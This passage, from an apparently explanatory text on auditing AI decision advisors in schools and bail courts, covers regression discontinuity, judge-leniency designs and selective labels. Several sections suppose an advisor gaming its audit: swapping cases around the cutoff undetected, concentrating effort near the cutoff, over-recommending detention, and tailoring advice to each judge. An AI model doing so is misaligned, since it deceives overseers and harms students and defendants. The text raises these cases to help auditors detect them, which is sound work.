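The standard check is a density test, which looks for a sudden change in the number of people at the cutoff. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) credits it to the economist Justin McCrary, who published it in 2008. The test would detect the pile of 140 students at 17. It would miss the bias in the last row, where the bias is worst, because equal numbers crossed in each direction. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) also notes that the usual tests assume a continuous score, but absences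 come in whole days.

Auditors therefore also check whether traits that the treatment can't have changed jump at the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues found that scores were spread evenly around Wisconsin's cutoff and that students on both sides were similar in attendance, race and income. Singh and Stewart (2025), in *Placebo Discontinuity Design*, go further and correct the main estimate using the jump in a placebo outcome, which is one the treatment could not affect. The correction depends on finding a placebo outcome that responds to the sorting in the right way.

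### Other rules and selective publication

A jump in outcomes at the cutoff may be caused by another policy that uses the same cutoff. Missing 10% of the school year is a common definition of chronic absence, so if a district also sent legal warnings at that point, an auditor could not separate the warnings' effect from the flag's. In Kentucky, the risk category changed at the same score as the bail recommendation, but Albright could compare the gap at that score before and after the law. An auditor without earlier records can only check what else changes at the cutoff.

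Low power is a bigger problem when researchers or journals favor significant results, because the estimates that get reported tend to be exaggerated. Stommes and colleagues collected 45 cutoff studies from three leading political science journals. About three times as many main results fell just above the threshold for statistical significance as just below it, and most of the studies they could reanalyze had enough data to detect only large effects. Automatic bandwidth selection, which should limit an analyst's freedom, did not reduce the bunching. Stommes and colleagues suspect that insignificant results went unpublished. Economics journals don't show the same pattern for this method, possibly because economists tend to have more data.

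### People far from the cutoff

The estimate applies to people whose score is at the cutoff. Wisconsin's study therefore can't show whether the high-risk label helped a student with a 40% predicted chance of graduating, who may need something quite different from a student at 75%. When groups face different cutoffs, researchers can estimate effects between those cutoffs, as *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues, 2018) does under an assumption much like parallel trends.

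Comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff misses effects shared by both groups, which can be larger than the difference between them. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) reanalyzed a 2015 trial in Malawi that offered some pupils about $10 for scoring in the top 15% on an exam. Among sixth graders, winning the money appeared to raise later test scores. But comparison with pupils who had no such offer suggested that facing the demanding target had lowered scores by more than twice as much, perhaps because it discouraged pupils. The overall effect on pupils at the cutoff was therefore negative. This estimate assumes that pupils would have ranked in the same order with or without the offer.

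A warning system could do similar harm if teachers stopped watching for problems among students it hadn't labeled. Students on both sides of the cutoff might lose some of their teachers' attention, and comparing them would not reveal the loss.

### When the advisor produces the score

A school in Wisconsin could hardly push a student just over the cutoff on purpose, because it would have to predict how a large set of models would respond to a change in the student's record. But an advisor that produces the score can control which side of the cutoff a case falls on.

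An advisor could make Wisconsin's high-risk label look effective even if the label did nothing. If the 1,888 students near the cutoff were evenly divided, moving 23 certain dropouts out of the high-risk side and 23 certain graduates into it would make the label appear to raise the graduation rate by 4.9 points in a simple comparison. No score would have to change by more than 0.02, which is less than the system's margin of error. The density test would pass because equal numbers crossed in each direction. Tests of students' traits would also pass if the advisor chose students using information missing from the auditor's records. An advisor that could only find pairs whose chances of graduating differed by 20 points would need about 115 swaps for the same effect. Nothing suggests that Wisconsin did this, but training an advisor on the results of cutoff studies would reward it.

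Routine updates to a model can also make this comparison invalid. Wisconsin trains new models every year on the five most recent groups of students with known outcomes. If the warnings help, more of the flagged students will graduate, and later models trained on their records may stop flagging similar students. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, point out that one patient's treatment can then affect the scores of later patients, while the standard method assumes it doesn't. They propose calculating what each person would have scored under the earlier models and cutoffs, then comparing people with similar sets of scores. In one simulation, this gave an effect of 0.240 when the true one was 0.247. They have tested the method only in simulations, and it works only if the auditor can run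 every old version of the model.

Comparisons near a cutoff can also mislead, in a subtler way, when patients are scored repeatedly. Some hospital studies rank patients by their highest risk score during a stay, because that shows whether they ever triggered an alert. But an early alert changes a patient's care and therefore the later scores. A patient who would have become much sicker may peak just above the cutoff only because staff responded to the alert. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) gives a theoretical example in which alerts reduce the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points but appear to raise it by 1. There, alerts lower some patients' later scores and raise others' by the same amount, so the density test does not detect the problem. Using only each patient's first score solves the problem if early and late alerts work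 equally well.

An advisor can also look good without changing the scores, by doing its best work on cases near the cutoff, which are the ones the audit compares. Suppose it recommends help for 100 students, 10 of them close to the cutoff. It writes careful plans for those 10, which raise their chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, and generic plans for the other 90, which distract their teachers and lower their chance by 1 point. The audit would show a gain of 5 points, even though the average chance across all 100 students fell by 0.4 points. Poor advice about students just below the cutoff would widen the measured gap further.

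### Freezing the score and setting the cutoff elsewhere

Freezing the score means fixing the model and its inputs, scoring everyone once, and giving the scores to the auditor before anyone chooses the cutoff. An official with no stake in the result then sets the cutoff. The advisor can't arrange students around a cutoff that hasn't been chosen, and neither retraining nor later readings can move anyone across it. But the cutoff must be hard to guess. If everyone knows that a district has 200 mentors, the advisor can work out roughly where the cutoff will fall. Drawing it at random from a range would make this harder.

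Freezing the model doesn't prevent teachers from adjusting records before the scoring, and it doesn't help if other rules begin at the same score or too few students are near the cutoff. It also doesn't stop the advisor from writing better plans for students near the cutoff once it learns where the cutoff is. An auditor could limit this by having the advisor submit its plans along with the scores, or by checking a sample of plans for students far from the cutoff. A frozen model also becomes less accurate as conditions change, and by the time graduation results arrive, the district may be using a version that the audit didn't cover.

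Language models make this comparison harder because advice in prose has no score and so no cutoff. An adopter can ask the model for a number, but the same question may produce 58 on one attempt and 61 on the next. If the cutoff is 60 and the adopter always uses the first answer, this randomness helps the auditor because it puts similar people on different sides of the cutoff. But if a counselor who wants a mentor for a particular student can keep asking until the score reaches 60, the counselor is choosing who gets a mentor. The auditor would need a log of every attempt to know whether this happened.

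## Comparing judges who follow the advice to different degrees

Advice without a score has no cutoff, but an auditor can compare officials who follow it to different degrees. Many courts assign cases to judges by rotation, so similar defendants get different decisions depending on who is on duty. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from US bail courts. The advice there came from points-based risk scores or, in one simulation, a machine-learning model, but never from a language model.

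### A lottery of judges

In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey compared judges who had received their cases at random. The harshest imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. In *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (2025), Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie count at least 136 later studies that use such differences to estimate a decision's effects.

Suppose an advisor recommends releasing 2,000 people before trial, and the court randomly sends half of them to Judge A and half to Judge B. An auditor checks who has a job a year later.

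| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 600 |
| Released and in work a year later | 380 | 300 |
| Jailed | 200 | 400 |
| Jailed and in work a year later | 40 | 90 |
| All in work a year later | 420 | 390 |

Across both judges, 49% of the released people have jobs and 22% of the jailed ones do. That gap of 27 points includes selection bias, because judges tend to release people with steadier lives. The auditor instead compares everyone who went to Judge A with everyone who went to Judge B:

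effect of release = (42% − 39%) ÷ (80% − 60%) = 15 points

This is the same division as in a fuzzy cutoff design, with the judge in place of the cutoff. Economists call the judge an instrument, meaning something that changes the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. With many judges, the formula becomes

effect = Cov(Y, p) ÷ Cov(D, p)

where Y is the outcome, D is 1 for people who were released, p is the release rate of the judge who heard the case, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together.

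The 15 points apply only to the 200 people in every 1,000 whom Judge A would release and Judge B would jail. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) describes a study of Philadelphia and Miami in which judges would disagree about only about 13% of defendants. Those defendants were much more likely than others to face minor, nonviolent charges.

The 15 points are also the effect of release and not of the advice, which may change few decisions.

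The result also depends on which outcome the audit measures. In Philadelphia and Miami, detention made people 18.9 percentage points less likely to be arrested again before their case ended, but 12.1 points more likely afterward, perhaps because they had lost their jobs. An audit that counted only arrests before the end of the case would greatly overstate the benefit of advice to detain.

When there are many judges and each hears few cases, some selection bias returns, because a judge's measured release rate includes the decision in the case under study. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, recommend calculating the rate from the judge's other cases. Chyn and colleagues used a version of this method on 91,282 weekend cases in Miami-Dade County, leaving out all cases from the same shift because people arrested on the same day may be alike. They estimated that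 release lowered the chance of conviction by 43.1 percentage points, compared with 23.2 in an ordinary regression. The 95% confidence interval for the 43.1-point estimate ran from 3 to 83 points, so the size of the effect was very uncertain even with 146 judges and nine years of records.

### What has to be true of the judges

The assignment of cases to judges has to be as good as random. Courts rarely assign cases by lottery, so auditors look for judges who take turns hearing cases and compare cases within that rotation. Chyn and colleagues used only weekend hearings because a single judge handled the weekday ones. They then checked that defendants' records and charges did not predict how lenient their judge was.

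The comparison also requires that judges affect the outcome only through the decision under study. Suppose Judge A also sends people to a job program, which helps 20 more of the 1,000 find work. The auditor would then divide 5 points by 20 and report that release raises employment by 25 points instead of 15. An advisor that writes long reports makes this error more likely, because a judge who reads them closely may also use them to choose curfews, treatment or a lawyer.

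The last condition, monotonicity, is that the generally lenient judge treats no defendant more harshly than the strict one would. Suppose Judge A releases 250 people whom Judge B would jail, and jails 50 whom Judge B would release. Release raises the chance of a job by 4 points in the larger group and 30 points in the smaller one. Judge A's leniency then creates 10 jobs and costs 15, and the formula gives

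(10 − 15) ÷ (250 − 50) = −2.5 points

Release helped everyone in this example, yet the estimate is negative.

Advice can break this condition even when judges differ only in how much they trust the advisor. Suppose the advisor recommends releasing 800 people and detaining 200. A judge who follows 95% of both kinds of recommendation releases 770 people, and one who follows 75% releases 650. The first judge is more lenient overall but jails 190 of the 200 people recommended for detention, while the second jails only 150. An auditor should therefore analyze recommendations to release and recommendations to detain separately.

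### Testing the conditions

*Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) introduces a test of the last two conditions together. If both hold, two judges with the same release rate would release the same people, so their defendants should do equally well on average. Judges with similar release rates should also have similar results. For a yes-or-no outcome, a 2-percentage-point difference in release rates can't change the share of defendants with that outcome by more than 2 percentage points.

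Miami-Dade failed the test because judges with similar release rates had conviction rates that differed by more than chance could explain. The test can't show whether this happened because the judges influenced convictions in some other way, such as by appointing public defenders, or because they disagreed about which defendants to release.

Frandsen and colleagues also proposed weaker conditions under which the estimate is still a sensible average. One allows some disagreement, as long as, for every defendant, the judges who would grant release are on average more lenient than those who would refuse it. Chyn and colleagues checked this by dividing defendants into groups, and in every group, people with a more lenient judge were more likely to be released. Another condition is that the judges' other decisions are unrelated to their leniency. Chyn and colleagues had no data on those decisions,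 so they couldn't check this condition, and their 43-point estimate partly depends on it.

Researchers differ on how much a failed monotonicity test should worry an auditor. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) reports that tests frequently reject monotonicity and offers a way to calculate a range for the effect of a new policy, such as a release quota, without assuming monotonicity. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues are less concerned, citing research on courts where several judges vote on the same case, which makes disagreements visible. Judges there often violated strict monotonicity, but not badly enough to bias the estimates much. Bail judges sit alone, so researchers can't repeat that check on them.

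### Outcomes that nobody can record

Employment and convictions can be recorded for everyone, but the outcomes that bail advice tries to predict can be recorded only for people who are released. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes, a person in jail can't fail to appear in court. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, meaning that the outcome is recorded only for people who received one of the possible decisions. The same problem occurs in medicine, where doctors learn who has a disease only among the patients they test.

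Suppose an advisor recommends releasing 1,000 people. Judges release 700 of them, and 70 miss a hearing. The auditor wants to know how many would have missed one if the judges had followed the advice every time. The failure rate among the 700 is 10%, but judges may have jailed the other 300 for good reasons. Without any assumption about those 300, the auditor can only calculate the extremes:

- If none of the 300 would have missed a hearing, the rate is 70 ÷ 1,000 = 7%.
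- If all of them would have, the rate is (70 + 300) ÷ 1,000 = 37%.

The width of this range always equals the share of people in jail, here 30%, so collecting more cases would not narrow it.

More lenient judges would narrow the range. Suppose the court randomly sends another 1,000 such people to judges who release 900, of whom 108 miss a hearing. If everyone in this group went free, the failure rate would be between 10.8%, if none of the 100 detained people missed a hearing, and 20.8%, if all of them did. Because people were assigned randomly, both groups would have the same failure rate if everyone went free, up to chance error, so the rate must lie in both ranges. The first group's wider range contains the second's, so the rate is between 10.8% and 20.8%.

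### Reweighting past decisions

The auditor can get a single number only by assuming something about the people in jail. One option is to assume that the court's records contain everything relevant that the judges knew. The auditor can then use inverse-probability weighting, which gives each released person more weight the less likely people with similar records were to be released.

Suppose half of the first 1,000 people have never missed a hearing and half have.

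| Past record | People | Released | Chance of release | Missed a hearing | Missed ÷ chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never missed a hearing | 500 | 400 | 0.8 | 16 | 20 |
| Missed one before | 500 | 300 | 0.6 | 54 | 90 |

Each released person in the second row stands for 1.67 people, because judges released only 60% of that group. Adding the last column gives 110 missed hearings, or 11% if everyone had gone free. The same method can estimate the results of any new rule from a log of old decisions:

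estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ Mᵢ × Yᵢ ÷ eᵢ

Here n is the number of people in the log, and Yᵢ is 1 if person i failed. Mᵢ is 1 if the judge made the decision the new rule would have made, and eᵢ is the chance that a person with that record got that decision. Yᵢ is 0 for anyone the new rule would jail, since a jailed person can't miss a hearing.

The formula needs enough overlap between the advisor's recommendations and judges' past decisions. Suppose the advisor also recommends releasing 100 people accused of violence, but judges have released only one person of this kind, so his outcome counts for all 100. If he appears in court, the estimate for all 1,100 people is 10%, and if he doesn't, it is 19%. If judges have never released anyone like this, eᵢ is zero and the log has no information about them. The log therefore tends to have the least data on cases where a new advisor departs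 from past practice, which are the most interesting ones to evaluate.

Even plenty of overlap isn't enough if judges respond to things the records leave out, such as remorse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore gives exact answers only where there is overlap and the records account for the judges' choices, and it gives ranges otherwise.

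### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Comparing lenient judges with stricter ones can help account for information missing from the records. Among people released by judges with a 70% release rate, 10% missed a hearing, compared with 12% for judges with a 90% release rate. Extending a straight line through these points gives an estimate of 13% if everyone were released. This is higher than the 11% estimate from reweighting, as we would expect if judges noticed warning signs that weren't recorded.

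This approach doesn't need monotonicity, but it does assume that the trend across judges continues to the point where everyone is released. The 13% estimate implies that 22 of the last 100 people released would miss a hearing. If lenient judges jail only the most unreliable people, and 40 of those 100 would miss a hearing, the true rate is 14.8%. The method is safest when some judges already release nearly everyone.

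*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges who follow an algorithm's advice to different degrees to find out whether judges improve on the algorithm when they override it. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was a points-based score that recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

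A high override rate doesn't prove that a judge disagrees with the algorithm about who is dangerous. The judge may just want to jail more people, or fewer. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the comparison was with releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores:

cost of overriding = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

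Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again, and the misconduct rates for the judge and the algorithm cover only people who go free. The judge's rate is on record, but the algorithm's is not, because judges had jailed some of the low-scoring people it would have released. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues took everyone below a given score, plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of these people the judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a series of scores.

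An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points. On average, overriding the algorithm raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the standard error for that estimate was 14 points.

The finding that judges did worse than chance is surprising enough to check against the raw figures. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The extrapolated rate for all defendants was 14.7%. If both rates are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would make them safer than the defendants who were released. But the extrapolated rate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and an error of that size would change the 9% by about 6 points. The evidence that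 judges did worse than the algorithm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did worse than chance.

The main result held in several other checks. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the highest and lowest possible misconduct rates for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Assuming those extremes for every jailed defendant, without using the random assignment, would have put the share anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the share was 91%.

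The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, judges in this group put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, none of which the score included. They were also more likely to order treatment or counseling. If treatment prevents misconduct, these judges may have done better because they helped the people they released, rather than because they were better at choosing whom to release.

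Angelova and colleagues compared judges who saw the algorithm's advice with the algorithm acting alone, not with judges who had no advice, so we can't tell from the study whether the city gained by adopting the score. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. In Dane County, the score alone would have made more errors than the judge did.

### Why a simulated gain is not an effect of advice

The best-known figures in this field come from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases in New York City and simulated the results if it had made the decisions. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

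To address selective labels, Kleinberg and colleagues began one check with people whom lenient judges had released, since their outcomes are known, and let the algorithm choose some of them to jail. In the example above, the lenient judges released 900 people, and 108 missed a hearing. If the algorithm jailed 200 of the 900, including 60 of the 108 who missed a hearing, then 48 of the remaining 700 would miss one, compared with 70 of the 700 whom the stricter judges released. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done if released. But it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom every judge had jailed.

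Even a perfect simulation would measure the effect of replacing judges, but a court that buys an advisor keeps its judges. In Dane County, showing judges the score removed less than a fifth of their disagreements with it. If New York's judges had responded the same way, and the decisions they changed were typical, the 24.7% reduction would have been less than 5%. Judges might also override the advice in the cases where it would have helped most, as most judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done.

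A simulation also assumes that nothing else changes once a court uses an algorithm. Prosecutors may change what they charge people with, and judges may attach different conditions to release. The old records can't show how defendants would behave after such changes.

### Steering toward failures that nobody records

An advisor judged by recorded failures can improve its results by recommending detention more often, because courts record missed hearings but not needless detentions.

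This example uses the same 1,000 people as the reweighting example and assumes that the records include all the relevant information. If the advisor recommends releasing everyone and the judges agree, 110 people miss a hearing. If it recommends jailing the 500 who have missed a hearing before and the judges agree, 20 of the 500 people released miss one. The failure rate among released people falls from 11% to 4%, but 410 people who would have come to court are jailed, and no count of errors includes them.

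An advisor could reduce missed hearings without knowing who was risky. Jailing 500 people at random would halve the number, from 110 to 55. A system trained to reduce that number, with no penalty for detention, would learn to recommend jail even if no one intended it.

Judges may well follow the recommendations, as Kentucky judges did when the advice was to release. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a recommendation as a default that judges are reluctant to overrule. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

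In medicine, the same incentive can favor recommending less care. If a hospital counts only confirmed cases of a disease, an advisor that recommends fewer tests will appear to have made patients healthier.

The easiest way for an auditor to look for steering is to report the worst-case range next to the failure rate. If the failure rate improves while the range widens, that is a warning sign. When everyone in the example goes free, the rate is exactly 11%. When half go to jail, the recorded rate drops to 4%, but the range for all 1,000 people runs from 2% to 52%.

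Comparing advisors at the same release rate also prevents an advisor from looking better just because it jails more people. The advisor that jails 500 people at random, for example, still has an 11% failure rate among those released.

Judges who reject advice to detain provide the most direct evidence. If the people they release hardly ever miss court, the advisor is probably too strict. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants released against the advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with it, so the score identified riskier people. This check gets weaker as judges follow the advice more often, and it is impossible if they always follow it.

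The comparison between judges can also mislead if the advisor's recommendations depend on which judge will hear the case. A language model might learn to recommend only the safest people for release when the case goes to Judge A, who usually follows its advice, and to recommend riskier people when it goes to Judge B, who often ignores it. The people recommended for release would then do better under Judge A, and following the advice would appear to be the reason. Because the court still assigns judges at random, comparing all the defendants assigned to each judge would not reveal the problem. The auditor would have to compare only those recommended for release, or the court could collect every recommendation before assigning judges.

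## How closely these methods match randomized trials

All the methods so far rely on assumptions that an auditor can't test directly. But researchers can check a method's accuracy by applying it to a program that also had a randomized trial and comparing the results. Most of these comparisons concern job training and schools rather than AI advice. They show that quasi-experiments can come close to a trial's result, although economists disagree about how much that proves.

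### Replacing the control group

In a within-study comparison, a researcher takes a finished trial, sets aside its randomized control group and puts a different group in its place, such as people from a national survey. The researcher then estimates the effect with a quasi-experimental method and compares the answer with the trial's:

bias = (quasi-experimental estimate − trial estimate) ÷ standard deviation of the outcome

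The standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies from person to person, and dividing by it puts earnings and test scores on the same scale. Both estimates use the same treated people, so a difference between them must come from the new comparison group, the method or chance.

The best-known example is LaLonde's (1986) study of job training, *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work program guaranteed 9 to 18 months of work to people who had trouble finding any, including former offenders, school dropouts and women on welfare. It assigned places to applicants at random. After the program, men who got a place earned $886 a year more than men who did not, and women earned $851 more (in 1982 dollars). LaLonde then replaced the control groups with people from two national surveys. The table shows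 some of the results for men.

| Comparison group | Difference in 1978 earnings | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted for all recorded characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized control group | $886 | $847 | $662 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | −$15,578 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| Panel Study, men without work | $697 | $242 | $397 |
| Current Population Survey | −$8,870 | $1,714 | −$805 |
| Population Survey, poor and unemployed men | −$1,300 | −$1,637 | $1,466 |

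The men in the full Panel Study had earned about $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees, which explains the implausible estimate of −$15,578. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap like that, but its estimates still range from −$1,637 to $1,714. The trial's estimate has a standard error of $476, so several of the other estimates are statistically compatible with it. But without the trial, an auditor could not have known which ones to believe.

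The usual checks would not have helped much. One group of women from the Panel Study had earned almost the same as the trainees in 1975, and every method gave a similar estimate with them, about $2,100 too high. The estimate was too high because earnings in the trial's control group later rose by about $2,900 without the program, while the survey women's earnings rose by only about $700. Another group of women gave an estimate of $870, which was $19 from the trial's estimate. A careful researcher would have rejected that result, because the trainees had earned about $1,500 less than those women before the program, even after adjusting for age, schooling and race.

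### The dispute over matching

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, argued that LaLonde's surveys did contain suitable men, along with thousands of unsuitable ones. To find the suitable ones they used the propensity score, which is the chance that someone with given characteristics gets the treatment:

e(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x)

They compared trainees with survey men who had similar scores and discarded the other survey men. They also limited the analysis to men with two years of pre-program earnings records, because one bad year can make a steady worker look like someone who is rarely employed. For these men, the matched estimates were close to the trial's.

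In *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, Smith and Todd (2005) found that the estimates depended heavily on which men and which characteristics the analyst included. In a reply, *Practical propensity score matching*, Dehejia (2005) objected that they had reused propensity score models designed for other groups of men. When he fitted a new model for each group, the estimates matched the trial's again. He then tried the other groups' models to test how sensitive the estimates were to the choice of model.

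| Men included | Trial | Matched to Population Survey | Matched to Panel Study | Range using other groups' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde's | $886 | $880 | $863 | −$1,419 to $247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's | $1,794 | $1,589 | $1,869 | $1,283 to $1,991 |
| Smith and Todd's | $2,717 | $2,705 | $2,711 | −$77 to $1,494 |

Dehejia chose each model by how well it balanced the men's earlier characteristics, without using their later earnings. Even so, some of the agreement must be luck. The $880 estimate has a standard error of $817, and even a perfect method with that much noise would rarely come within $6 of the right answer. The last column is more informative. Dehejia conceded that a careful researcher would not have trusted matching for LaLonde's men or Smith and Todd's, because small changes to the model moved the estimates so much. An auditor can run the same check without a trial.

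### Forty years later

Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, applied a range of modern methods, some using machine learning, to the men in Dehejia and Wahba's sample. Overlap mattered more than the choice of method. A plain comparison with the Population Survey put the effect at −$8,497 before Imbens and Xu removed men who had no close counterpart, and at $1,483 afterward. Once those men were removed, the more sophisticated estimates all clustered around $1,911, the trial's figure for the remaining men.

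With the Panel Study, the methods' estimates also agreed with one another, but all of them were negative, while the trial's figure for those men was $306. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test using earnings in 1975, before the program began. Every method produced a large negative "effect" with both surveys. The Population Survey data therefore failed the test even though they had given the right answer. LaLonde's Panel Study women, by contrast, passed the checks but gave the wrong answer. An auditor can use a placebo test to judge how much to trust an estimate, but not to establish whether the estimate is correct.

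Some data do pass placebo tests. Imbens and Xu cite a study of Massachusetts lottery players that had six years of earnings from before each win, and the placebo tests showed almost no effect. They advise auditors to find out first how people came to be treated, then make sure the treated and untreated groups overlap, run placebo tests, and look at how effects vary between people.

How a program's effect varies between people is harder to estimate than its average effect. When Imbens and Xu used the full Population Survey to estimate the effect for each type of trainee, the estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102. With the trial's control group, they ranged from −$236 to $3,817, even though the two averages were close. This matters when auditing an AI advisor whose main job is to say who should get help, because a quasi-experiment could estimate the average effect correctly but misidentify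 who benefited. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes newer methods that search for the subgroups where a trial and a quasi-experiment disagree.

### How large the errors usually are

Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, combined 39 within-study comparisons, most of them about education or job training. They checked whether each quasi-experiment had an earlier measure of the outcome, a comparison group from the same area, and a wide range of other background data. They counted a bias of up to 0.10 standard deviations as tolerable, which is about enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. They used two statistical models, one more cautious than the other, to estimate how often a future study would meet that standard.

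| Features of the comparison | Average bias | Spread of biases (standard deviation) | Chance of tolerable bias, cautious model | Chance of tolerable bias, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −0.34 | 0.55 | 26% | 10% |
| Earlier measure of the outcome only | 0.00 | 0.15 | 55% | 63% |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.06 | 69% | 99% |

Adjusting for an earlier measure of the outcome removes much of the bias in a comparison without randomization. Auditors can do this for attendance, since schools have records of how often each pupil was absent last year. Graduation happens only once, so auditors have to adjust for weaker substitutes such as grades.

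Reviews of other designs also found little bias on average. *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Chaplin, Cook and colleagues, 2018) combined 15 tests of cutoff studies and found an average bias below 0.01 standard deviations, though the comparison covers only people at the cutoff. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (Coopersmith, Cook and colleagues, 2022) found an average bias between −0.01 and 0.04 standard deviations for before-and-after studies that had a comparison group. In the Oregon insurance study, the before-and-after estimate that pointed in the wrong direction did not use a comparison group.

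These averages come from 39 comparisons that used only 25 trials. About 60% of them concerned reading or math, and each row of the table draws on a different set of studies. *Lurking Inferential Monsters?* (2019) found only seven school programs for which anyone had compared a trial with matching or statistical adjustment. Researchers making these comparisons could also usually look up the trial's result before choosing their analysis, which an auditor can't do.

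### A trial of early warnings in 73 schools

A few randomized trials of algorithmic advice can be compared with the quasi-experiments. *Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 37 high schools in three Midwestern states to start using an early-warning system in 2014–15 and 36 to wait a year. The schools had 37,671 first- and second-year students. The system flags students using signs such as absence and failed courses, and gives staff a seven-step process for responding.

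After a year, 10% of students in schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the others, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%. Suspensions and the share of students behind on credits were the same in both groups. The cause of the improvement is unclear, because few schools carried out the seven steps properly, and schools with the system didn't review their data more often or offer more kinds of help than the others.

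The cutoff study in Florida, by contrast, found that similar flags had no detectable effect on attendance overall. Both results may be right. The trial compared whole schools, so it would detect a benefit shared by every student, for example if the system made staff more attentive to absence in general, while a comparison at the cutoff would miss it. The Florida study also measured attendance a year later, when an early gain could have faded. The uncertain Wisconsin estimate of 4.8 points is for graduation, which the trial did not measure.

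The trial also shows that a tolerance of 0.10 standard deviations can be wide. For chronic absence in these schools, it equals about 3 percentage points. The trial found a fall of 4 points, so a quasi-experiment could have reported a fall of anywhere from 1 to 7 points and still met that standard.

### Final results from Dane County

In Dane County's trial of risk scores, staff showed the judge the score if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the first 12 months of cases and found little overall effect on decisions or on what arrestees did. Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2025 analysis used the same early cases, about 40% of the total.

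*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. With all the cases included, the effect on decisions was clearer. Among arrestees with a new-crime risk score of 5 out of 6, 45% were released without paying when the court saw the score, compared with 58% when it did not. But 28% of all arrestees were accused of a new crime when the court saw the score and 27% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not measurably change either.

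Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The score predicted behavior poorly in Dane County, and cash bail seemed to change the behavior of only about 5% of arrestees. If that 5% applies to people with a score of 5, moving 13% of them from free release to cash bail would prevent misconduct by fewer than 1 in 100 of them. The trial could not have detected an effect that small, because with about 2,300 cases in each group, its margin of error for new crimes is roughly 2.5 percentage points.

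In most of the quasi-experiments on risk scores, the scores changed decisions more than outcomes. Sloan and colleagues found that in Texas even the change in decisions faded within about two months. Kentucky's judges responded more strongly, perhaps because the law there required them to explain any departure from the recommendation.

The Dane County trial could also have understated the effect. If seeing scores in some cases had taught the judge to assess risk differently in every case, the decisions made with and without scores would have become more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite evidence against this, but a study that compares a court before and after adoption would include any such learning in its estimate.

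The trials and the quasi-experiments examined different tools in different places, so they don't provide a within-study comparison. Researchers could make one with Dane County's data by replacing the cases without scores with cases from a neighboring county. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), courts in Dane County were to receive the score in every eligible case from January 2020. The final results came four years later.

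### What economists still disagree about

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics*, complained that published estimates depended on choices readers never saw. In his example, reasonable choices of variables could make executions appear either to prevent murders or to cause them. He wanted researchers to report the full range of estimates from different models.

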